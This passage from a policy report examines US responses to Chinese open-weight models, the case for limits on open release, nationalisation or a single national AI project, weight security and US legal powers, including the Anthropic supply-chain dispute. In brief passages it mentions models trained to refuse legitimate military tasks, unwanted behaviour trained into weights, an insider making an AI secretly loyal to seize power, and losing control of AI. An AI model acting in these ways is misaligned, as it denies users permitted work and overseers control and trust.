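Existing limits mostly concern government use. Texas, for example, barred DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025. Such a ban stops employees from sending data to the app's Chinese operator, but the same developer's weights can run on an American server without sending anything to China. Federal practice has been inconsistent. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer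 of copying Anthropic's technology.

The newest idea is to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed this. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. It would aim to discourage use through embarrassment, without a ban that might anger Beijing or American industry.

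A company that chose its own model, as Airbnb did, could easily comply with a disclosure rule. Compliance would be harder for a company whose programmers use Cursor, because it may not know that Composer 2 began as Kimi. A rule that covered only direct use would miss many products built on Chinese weights, but extending it to everything inside a supplier's software would require companies to get reliable information from every supplier.

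Congress has also put pressure on individual companies. The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation this year and wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Moolenaar says that some risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own computers. He could be right, because a developer can train unwanted behaviour into a model's weights, and moving the model to an American server won't remove it.

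Any restriction would affect many users. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many models. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole American market, because large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter attracts people who shop around.

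### Whether open release should have a limit

In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other large companies published a letter defending open weights, and more than 230 companies and organisations have signed it. OpenAI signed a few days after publication, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. Some signatories would profit from open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power.

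The comparison with software works well for cost and shared learning but is weaker for security. A company that runs flawed software wants to install the fix because the flaw puts the company at risk. Someone who uses a model to attack other people has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

A stronger argument for open release is that it limits the power of the leading companies. If Anthropic raises its prices or refuses a customer, that customer can adapt a published model and run it elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. Just Security similarly expects that shutting down American open development would send users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

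Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, worries that free models will discourage investment at the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are better, and that if customers stop paying, the extra quality wasn't worth the price. This doesn't fully answer Ball, because a valuable model can still lose money if others match it too soon. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. The developer loses $400 million if its lead lasts four months and makes $200 million if it lasts eight. Ball's concern becomes more serious as leads get shorter, but the leading companies have kept increasing their spending while open models stayed close behind.

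Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments, which hosted access rarely allows. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier reasoning model to study. Some of this work could continue under private agreements with closed developers, but those developers would choose the researchers and could end their access.

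Published weights also give users some independence from governments. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. An order like the one against Fable 5 would not have affected a French hospital with its own copy of a model. The hospital could also keep using a Chinese model if relations with Beijing broke down.

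The case for a limit is strongest for models that could help someone cause great harm. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that CSET quotes, has argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable models may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Testing every release reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose evaluators approve 20 capable open models a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of containing a dangerous skill they missed. The chance that at least one such model is released in a year is about 33 per cent. When somebody discovers the mistake, the host of a closed model can add safeguards, but the publisher of an open model can't add them to copies it no longer controls.

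Delaying publication is also valuable even if rivals will eventually publish models with the same skill. A few months can be enough for software companies to find and fix the flaws that a new model would expose, which was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A danger threshold could then rise as defences improve. Developers would publish models below it as they do now, and withhold any model above it until defenders had caught up.

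R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether restricting one provider controls a capability, since the restriction may only determine who gets the capability easily and who has to look elsewhere. This objection is strong once an equivalent model is freely available, but weaker at the frontier, where an attacker may have no alternative for several months. Just Security warns that export controls would destroy open access by requiring developers to identify their users, while doing little about misuse at home. A safety test before publication would avoid that problem because it applies to the model, whatever the user's nationality.

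The two sides in the dispute over banning open models are closer than they appear. According to *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied supporting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The mandatory testing he favours would cover sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but wants developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic would benefit commercially if open competitors faced more rules, so an independent body should set the tests. The cost of testing also matters, because Amazon could pay for months of it more easily than a university.

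An American threshold would not restrict foreign releases. Anthropic argues that the main danger from China is an authoritarian government with powerful AI, whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. Restricting American businesses that download Kimi would not prevent such a model. It might reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but that is a separate aim and should be weighed against the higher prices those businesses would pay.

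Users who rely on Chinese models for independence also risk losing access to new ones if Beijing stops their release. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) sees draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from open weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks that Beijing isn't stopping the releases now but is making clear that it can. If it did, the French hospital could keep using its downloaded model, but it would probably want a better one within a year or two and would have to find another developer willing to publish one.

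## What a single national developer would need, and what it would change

A state that owned its country's only frontier developer wouldn't have to persuade a company to keep its weights secret or turn customers away, because officials would make those decisions themselves. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He allowed for arrangements looser than seizure, including defence contracts and voluntary agreements. The government had not announced a project by early December 2026, but the forecast could still come true.

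### From contracts to full ownership

Under soft nationalisation, a state can gain a lot of control over AI developers before it owns any of them. People who use the term mostly expect the US government to add controls one at a time as its security worries grow, and to merge the developers only as a last resort. They point out that Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of those businesses, so taking over the laboratories would damage two of the largest companies in the world.

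Critics of this forecast answer that such obstacles matter only in normal times. If officials came to believe that AI threatened the country's survival, they would find the money and legal authority to take over. That may be true, but even frightened officials might decide against ownership if they could get the control they wanted without paying for it.

The events of 2026 fit the softer forecast better. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 without owning a share of Anthropic. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

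| Step | What the state gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or procurement rule | Influence over companies that want its business | February 2026 order to agencies to stop using Anthropic |
| Security rule | Power to delay a model or restrict its users | June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Passive shareholding | A share of the profits | Intel |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions | U.S. Steel |
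| Shares with votes and board seats | A say in everything the board decides | Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal |
| Merger under state direction | Decisions on training, customers and publication | None |

A state can skip steps, and a later step doesn't always give it more control than an earlier one. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, so it gives officials less power over the company than one letter gave them over Anthropic.

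### Government shares in AI companies

The US government already owns shares in companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for nearly 10 per cent of Intel, with the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority control of its factories. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes that deal and the 2026 talks about a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, then worth nearly $43 billion. OpenAI offered the stake before officials asked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants rival developers to contribute the same share to a public fund like the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil.

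Anthropic reportedly took no part in these talks (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). When TIME asked President Trump in the autumn about investing in both companies, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Even a small stake without voting rights could change how the government regulates AI. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5 per cent of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) would be worth about $800 billion. If a safety rule cut the value of all six by a tenth, the fund would lose $80 billion, which would give officials a financial reason to weaken the rule. The fund would also lose money when a free open-weight model took customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, which might tempt officials to protect those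 companies from newer developers.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes safeguards against this conflict. A separate fund would hold the shares, with capped or suspended voting rights, and the companies would get no exemption from antitrust or liability law. These rules would make direct interference harder, but officials would still know what each new regulation cost the fund.

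Senator Sanders's plan goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies and give the government votes and board seats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. With half the shares in every leading developer, the government could make them all follow one policy on training and release. The result would resemble a single national developer even if the companies kept separate names and staff. A golden share could give the government much narrower power. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for a government veto that would apply when public safety is threatened.

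Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the US take full ownership of the two companies if they fail financially. (Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) The government would turn the companies' research into something like a national laboratory and run their computing as a public utility. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the companies can make a lasting profit, because models go out of date within months and open-weight developers give away similar ones.

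Investors have not yet rejected OpenAI. In October it was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). Even if both companies failed, nationalising them would leave Google, Meta and others in private hands, and those companies could hire researchers who refused the civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders recommend.

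In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) supports nationalisation regardless of the markets because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. This is an argument about control, so a licensing system might satisfy it at a much lower cost than buying the companies.

### Whether the market could leave only one developer

Some people support a single project because they think one will emerge anyway, and they would rather design it early. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson agree that early design would be better if centralisation were certain, but they don't think it is. Rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but more than one can survive if customers spend enough.

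Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, and each developer has to spend $30 billion a year to stay at the frontier. If the developers share the revenue equally, three of them can cover their costs. If revenue then doubles to $200 billion while each developer's costs quadruple to $120 billion, only one can survive. Ordinary competition could therefore produce a single developer, but only if costs keep rising faster than revenue. Antitrust law would discourage developers from merging into one.

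A developer might also pull far ahead by using its own AI to speed up its research. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective" compute as its best model, a measure that counts both computing and better methods. If computing grows fourfold a year and better methods triple what it can achieve, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months. Rivals that relied on the purchased weights would then be further behind the leader than most measurements show the best open-weight developers to be now.

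### What one project would need

Computing would be the largest running cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of that pays for ordinary cloud services and for serving customers, so a national project could manage with less. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing costs at nearly $10 billion in one quarter, or about $40 billion a year. A project combining three developers of that size would cost about $120 billion a year. By comparison, the federal research and development budget is about $200 billion, according to Schneier and Sanders.

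Buying the companies would cost far more. Paying full price for OpenAI alone, at the valuation it was seeking in October, would cost as much as seven years of the federal research budget. Some of the sellers would be foreign, since funds from the United Arab Emirates have discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI's current round. The government might avoid a purchase by ordering the companies to accept contracts, though how far the law allows that is disputed.

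The project would also need the companies' researchers, and many of them are foreign nationals. A project that hired only Americans would have far fewer candidates, since many top AI researchers were educated in China. The June order against Anthropic raised the same problem, because it covered the company's own foreign staff. If a merged project had 3,000 technical staff and a third were foreign nationals (both figures are invented), officials would have to clear or replace 1,000 people.

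A government that merged the companies to go faster might also lose some of the people it needed most, because researchers can quit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Finally, the state would have to stop rival training runs. Officials could probably find a very large run inside the country, but they would also need the power to forbid it. In a 30 November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. He intended this authority to regulate several companies, but officials could also use it to approve only one.

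The government might also stop rivals by buying up the computing power they need. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks this could amount to a ban on other frontier training runs without formal nationalisation (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Such purchases would not stop Moonshot from training in China, or an American start-up from fine-tuning a copy of Ergo on a few dozen chips.

### Protecting the weights from theft

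A state project would lose much of its advantage if another country stole its weights. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND set out five security levels for weights, each defined by the most capable attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
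| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

The highest security level calls for measures that would change how a developer works. Researchers would train and study models on a network with no outside connection. Special hardware would let people use a model but not read its weights, and physical constraints would limit how much data could leave the building. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, a private company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

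Limiting outgoing data would slow a theft, but it would also limit how many people the developer could serve. If a building can send out only one megabit a second, a thief would need about 102 days to copy out a file as large as Ergo's (1.1 terabytes), and somebody might notice in that time. The same connection could send answers to only about 1,250 people at once, if each received 100 characters a second. Serving a million people at once at that rate would require a connection that could carry the whole file out in about three hours.

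A project with this level of security could do research and serve a few government agencies, but it would have trouble selling its best model to the public. The state would have to either fund most of the project from taxes or serve paying customers from a less secure copy of the model, which spies could try to steal instead.

### Rules for stopping a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that would make a single project safer, without arguing for or against having one. Several of them are ways to stop work that has become dangerous. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, and a board would make the final decision. She thinks a single project would have an advantage here, because it could set one standard for pausing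 without the risk that an American rival would ignore it.

The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would have to give it legal power over the project. Staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe before and after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving it new permissions. More than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. Auditors would check whether staff followed the rules, and another team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep that team separate from the people managing the risks, so that the managers' preferences don't influence its estimates.

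Staff would also send the board reports every few months, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous skill, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. In the companies' own rules, as she described them in 2025, that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind, so hundredfold growth would trigger six, three and two reports respectively. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on the one US intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

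Hastings-Woodhouse expects that nobody will be able to show convincingly that the most advanced models are safe by the time the project can train them. The project would therefore probably need to pause at times. This could put the board in a very difficult position, because a government that had merged its developers to beat China would not want to give up its lead. To make an international slowdown possible, she proposes a separate project, perhaps at a national laboratory, to work out how countries could check whether others were secretly training large models.

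Her board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. Other officials would decide how to use it, and she excludes the danger of concentrated power from her proposal. A model could therefore pass every check and still help a president spy on political opponents.

### Whether one project would slow the race

A single American project could be careful without an American rival overtaking it. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but think regulation could achieve much of the same effect. They add that competitors sometimes improve safety, for example by examining one another's models or publishing safety research to look more responsible.

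Readers who discussed their note were less confident about regulation, and later events partly support both sides. Anthropic recently delayed pre-training its next model for six weeks, so a company can slow down while it still has rivals. But Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". According to Ya Libnan, the United States had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. David Sacks objects that large companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants and start-ups couldn't. If Sacks is right, regulation meant to replace a single project could reduce the number of developers.

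The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged American project could put more computing into one training run, which might give it a longer lead and more time to pause later. If n equal developers pool their computing, and the amount each would have used grows by a factor of g a year, the merger moves them ahead by

months gained = 12 × ln(n) / ln(g)

If capability depended only on computing, and computing grew fourfold a year, merging three developers would add about nine and a half months to the American lead. The lead would grow from the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours estimates to about 16. This gain would come only once, because there would be no more developers to merge.

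China could respond by pooling its own developers. If it combined four equal developers with the same growth rate, it would gain 12 months, and the American lead would fall to about four months. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that China might try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors warned in a paper that a "Manhattan Project" for AGI "risks prompting hostile countermeasures", according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025).

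The merged project might also make worse use of its computing power. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition shows an industry which ideas work, and that both full and soft nationalisation would replace this process with political decisions. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note thought that nuclear fusion research had slowed drastically after governments concentrated funding on one design. Another replied that fusion may have been too hard until better materials became available.

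Thierer's argument is strong for ordinary products, since officials are unlikely to guess what millions of customers want. It is weaker for a model that could help people attack a power grid, because the people harmed may not be its customers. He would deal with concerns about AI through generally applicable regulation and broad taxes.

Some people would consider it an advantage if a single project were slower than several. A faster one would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time for safety research. One reader therefore suggested comparing one project with several at the same level of capability, rather than on the same date.

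### Whether one project would be easier to protect

A single project would have fewer networks to defend and could call on the government's best security experts. But it would be a more valuable target, and China might start trying to break in earlier. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government project could grow larger than all the companies it replaced combined. If three developers with 100 employees each became one project with 1,000, more people could leak its secrets.

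Readers replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If each of three projects has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 27 per cent. A single project could therefore be more than twice as likely to have its weights stolen as any one of the three and still be safer than all three together.

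The same calculation applies to accidents. One reader compared each new project to a draw from an urn containing a few disastrous AI systems, so that more projects mean more chances of disaster. The comparison overstates the advantage of a single project, which would also make several draws as it trained successive models. The risks also aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. In that case, having several developers would neither help much nor add much risk.

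The security argument for centralisation seems stronger against criminals and small states than against China. Many attackers would give up if the weights became much harder to steal, but China would have the skill and a stronger reason to keep trying. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, but they acknowledge that they are not security experts. If a state-run site were the only kind that could reach RAND's fifth security level, the case for a single project would be much stronger.

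### Who could check the project

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, and customers could not take their business elsewhere. The project would work more closely with the government and so be a less independent check on officials. In the worst case, someone inside could train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person and then use it to seize power.

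Others object to such a project even if good people run it. Everyone else would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever was in charge, and a position with that much power would attract people who wanted it for themselves. People with roughly equal power also keep one another in check, and the head of a single project would escape much of that pressure. Three projects would reduce these dangers but not remove them, since the three developers could work together against everyone else.

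Some readers thought the note gave too much weight to power. One pointed out that nobody wants a pluralistic market in weapons of mass destruction. Another argued that the distribution of power among people matters only if people stay in control of AI, so anyone who expects people to lose control should worry about that first.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose two people agree that a single project would reduce that risk by a tenth but add 2 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. If one puts the risk of losing control at 50 per cent, the project removes 5 points of risk and is worth having. If the other puts it at 8 per cent, the project removes only 0.8 points, less than the 2 it adds, and isn't worth having. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from AI with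 the wrong goals below 10 per cent and also doubt that centralisation would reduce it much.

The encryption findings of 2026 are a small example of what independent developers add, because two companies made them and told the public. In a single national project, only the state would have known about them. The NSA might have wanted to keep the weaknesses secret and use them to break foreign codes, and there would have been no second developer to reveal them.

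## What United States law allows a government to take or restrict

Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI developer, so a president who wanted to do it would have to rely on statutes written for factories, foreign assets, patents and nuclear weapons. Officials can use these laws to make a company sell to the government or keep certain information secret. It is much less clear that the laws allow officials to take a model's weights or stop a company from training models.

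| Power | What officials could do to a developer | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put military orders first and demand information | No power to take ownership |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Purely domestic work |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Keep a patent application secret | Anything the developer doesn't try to patent |
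| Atomic Energy Act | Keep nuclear-weapons data secret | Other dangerous skills, such as hacking |
| Eminent domain | Take property and pay for it | Needs a statute and money from Congress |
| Procurement exclusion | Remove a developer from government work | Private sales |

### Priority orders and demands for information

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic. The military wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company would not allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he might otherwise exclude it from defense work or use the act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's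 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips to serve its business customers, and the military places an order that needs 3,000 of them. The developer would have to serve the military first and divide the other 7,000 among its business customers. The act protects the developer if those customers sue over broken contracts.

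The government's power to order a change to the product is more doubtful. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems. That reply would not work for an order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests, because retraining would be new work.

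Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas. President Biden's 2023 order used the act to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act, and whether permanent monitoring of AI developers qualifies is debatable. President Trump revoked Biden's order before any court decided the question.

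The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them, which makes the act a poor basis for a permanent system of control.

Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, a less well-known provision, goes further by letting the president take possession of a company's plant and run it, with compensation, if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Congress wrote the section with factories and mines in mind. A court would have to decide whether a hosted model is an "article", and the government would have to explain why a model that millions of civilians use is exclusively for the armed forces.

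### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions. It would be an obvious basis for punishing Moonshot over distillation, or for stopping an American developer from serving particular foreign customers.

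Foreign investment might extend this power to American developers. If funds from the United Arab Emirates buy shares in OpenAI, officials could claim that foreigners have an interest in OpenAI's property, including its weights. This would be an aggressive reading, because a company's assets belong to the company, not its shareholders. Even if a court accepted it, the president could only freeze the property or forbid its use, because the act lets him confiscate property only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States.

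The act also exempts most "informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights qualify, although the exemption doesn't cover some items under export control.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president can't use the act to impose tariffs. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them, a power no earlier president had claimed under the act. A developer ordered to hand over its weights would likewise object that Congress doesn't grant such a large power through a verb as general as "regulate". An order to stop serving a sanctioned foreign company would be much easier to defend, because the act includes the words "block" and "prohibit".

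### Secrecy orders and restricted data

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret when a defence agency considers disclosure dangerous. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. Roughly 6,000 orders are in force. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes.

Developers can easily avoid this act because they rarely need to patent a model. They protect weights and training methods as trade secrets, which require no application. When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, officials could have used the act to keep the discovery secret only if one of the companies had tried to patent it.

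The Atomic Energy Act covers more people but a much narrower subject. It restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The restriction applies even to someone who works out a bomb design without seeing a government document. A developer whose model produced such a design would have to keep the design secret. Officials might argue that the developer must also keep the weights secret if users could reliably extract the design from them, but they couldn't use the act to restrict a model for being good at breaking into computers.

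Congress could write a similar rule for AI that made certain weights secret from the moment they are created. Developers would find it hard to obey because, unlike a physicist who knowingly draws a bomb, they often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, when the secret would already exist.

### What the government would have to pay

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market value of what the owner loses. The president can use this power only where Congress has authorised it, and the general federal condemnation statute covers real estate. Officials could therefore take a data centre more easily than a company's shares or a model's weights.

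Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* gives two inconsistent values for the company, about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.27 trillion after the shares had risen 17 per cent. The two values may be based on different numbers of shares. Even the lower one is more than six times the annual federal research budget. Adding OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking in October brings the total to about $2.7 trillion, more than a third of annual federal spending.

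Taking a copy of the weights could cost the government far less. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets, so an order to hand over weights might be a taking even if the developer kept its own copy. But the payment would depend on the developer's loss. Suppose a model would earn $20 billion over its life after running costs, including $1 billion from the military. If the military takes a copy and uses it only for its own work, the developer loses about $1 billion. If officials also give the weights to rivals and this halves the model's other earnings, the loss is about $10.5 billion.

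The government might not have to compensate a developer it orders to stop training. During the Second World War, officials closed gold mines so that miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had restricted the mines without taking them over. A developer would reply that its value depends on its next model. Courts consider the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the kind of government action. A claim over a one-month pause would almost certainly fail, while a permanent ban that left a data centre worthless would give the owner a better case. Developers that have asked for a law to block unsafe models would also find it harder to argue that they didn't expect one.

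These rules give a government reason to control a company rather than own it. It can restrict a trillion-dollar company through a licence at little cost, but would have to pay a trillion dollars to buy it. The Cairo Review likewise expects private ownership to continue under increasing supervision, since a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and antitrust that nobody could settle quickly.

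### Excluding a developer from government work

When Anthropic refused the military's terms, the government chose to exclude it. The company had a Top Secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

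| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | In force, with a rehearing request |

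Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found almost no evidence of such a risk. The government relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, dated after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the military's systems. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

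Michael also undermined his own case by emailing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Lin, ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no power to make contractors cut all ties with the company. Her ruling left the department free to buy AI from another supplier.

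The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. FASCSA lists sabotage among its risks but also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that this doesn't require malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply changed versions. The judges also accepted that officials had acted urgently, with a war against Iran about to begin, and that the designation came after contract talks failed and had nothing to do with Anthropic's public statements.

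Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system would fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop foreign sabotage and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

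The military is reasonably concerned that a model trained to refuse certain tasks may also refuse a legitimate one, since a commander needs to know whether a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument against Lin's decision. But this is mainly a reason to buy a different model. It doesn't explain why a contractor should also have to stop using Claude. The majority's reading would also cover almost any software company, since any of them could change its next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would be a risk if it said it would cut off a customer who didn't pay.

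The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. They are harder to reconcile on motive, because the same officials took both actions in the same dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

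Until then, the surviving designation binds contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat it as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's products. The designation does not ban Claude from everything a contractor does. Some contracts require the contractor to report Anthropic products in its government work and remove them if told to, but whether this covers administrative work such as payroll depends on the circumstances. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the California case said the Section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

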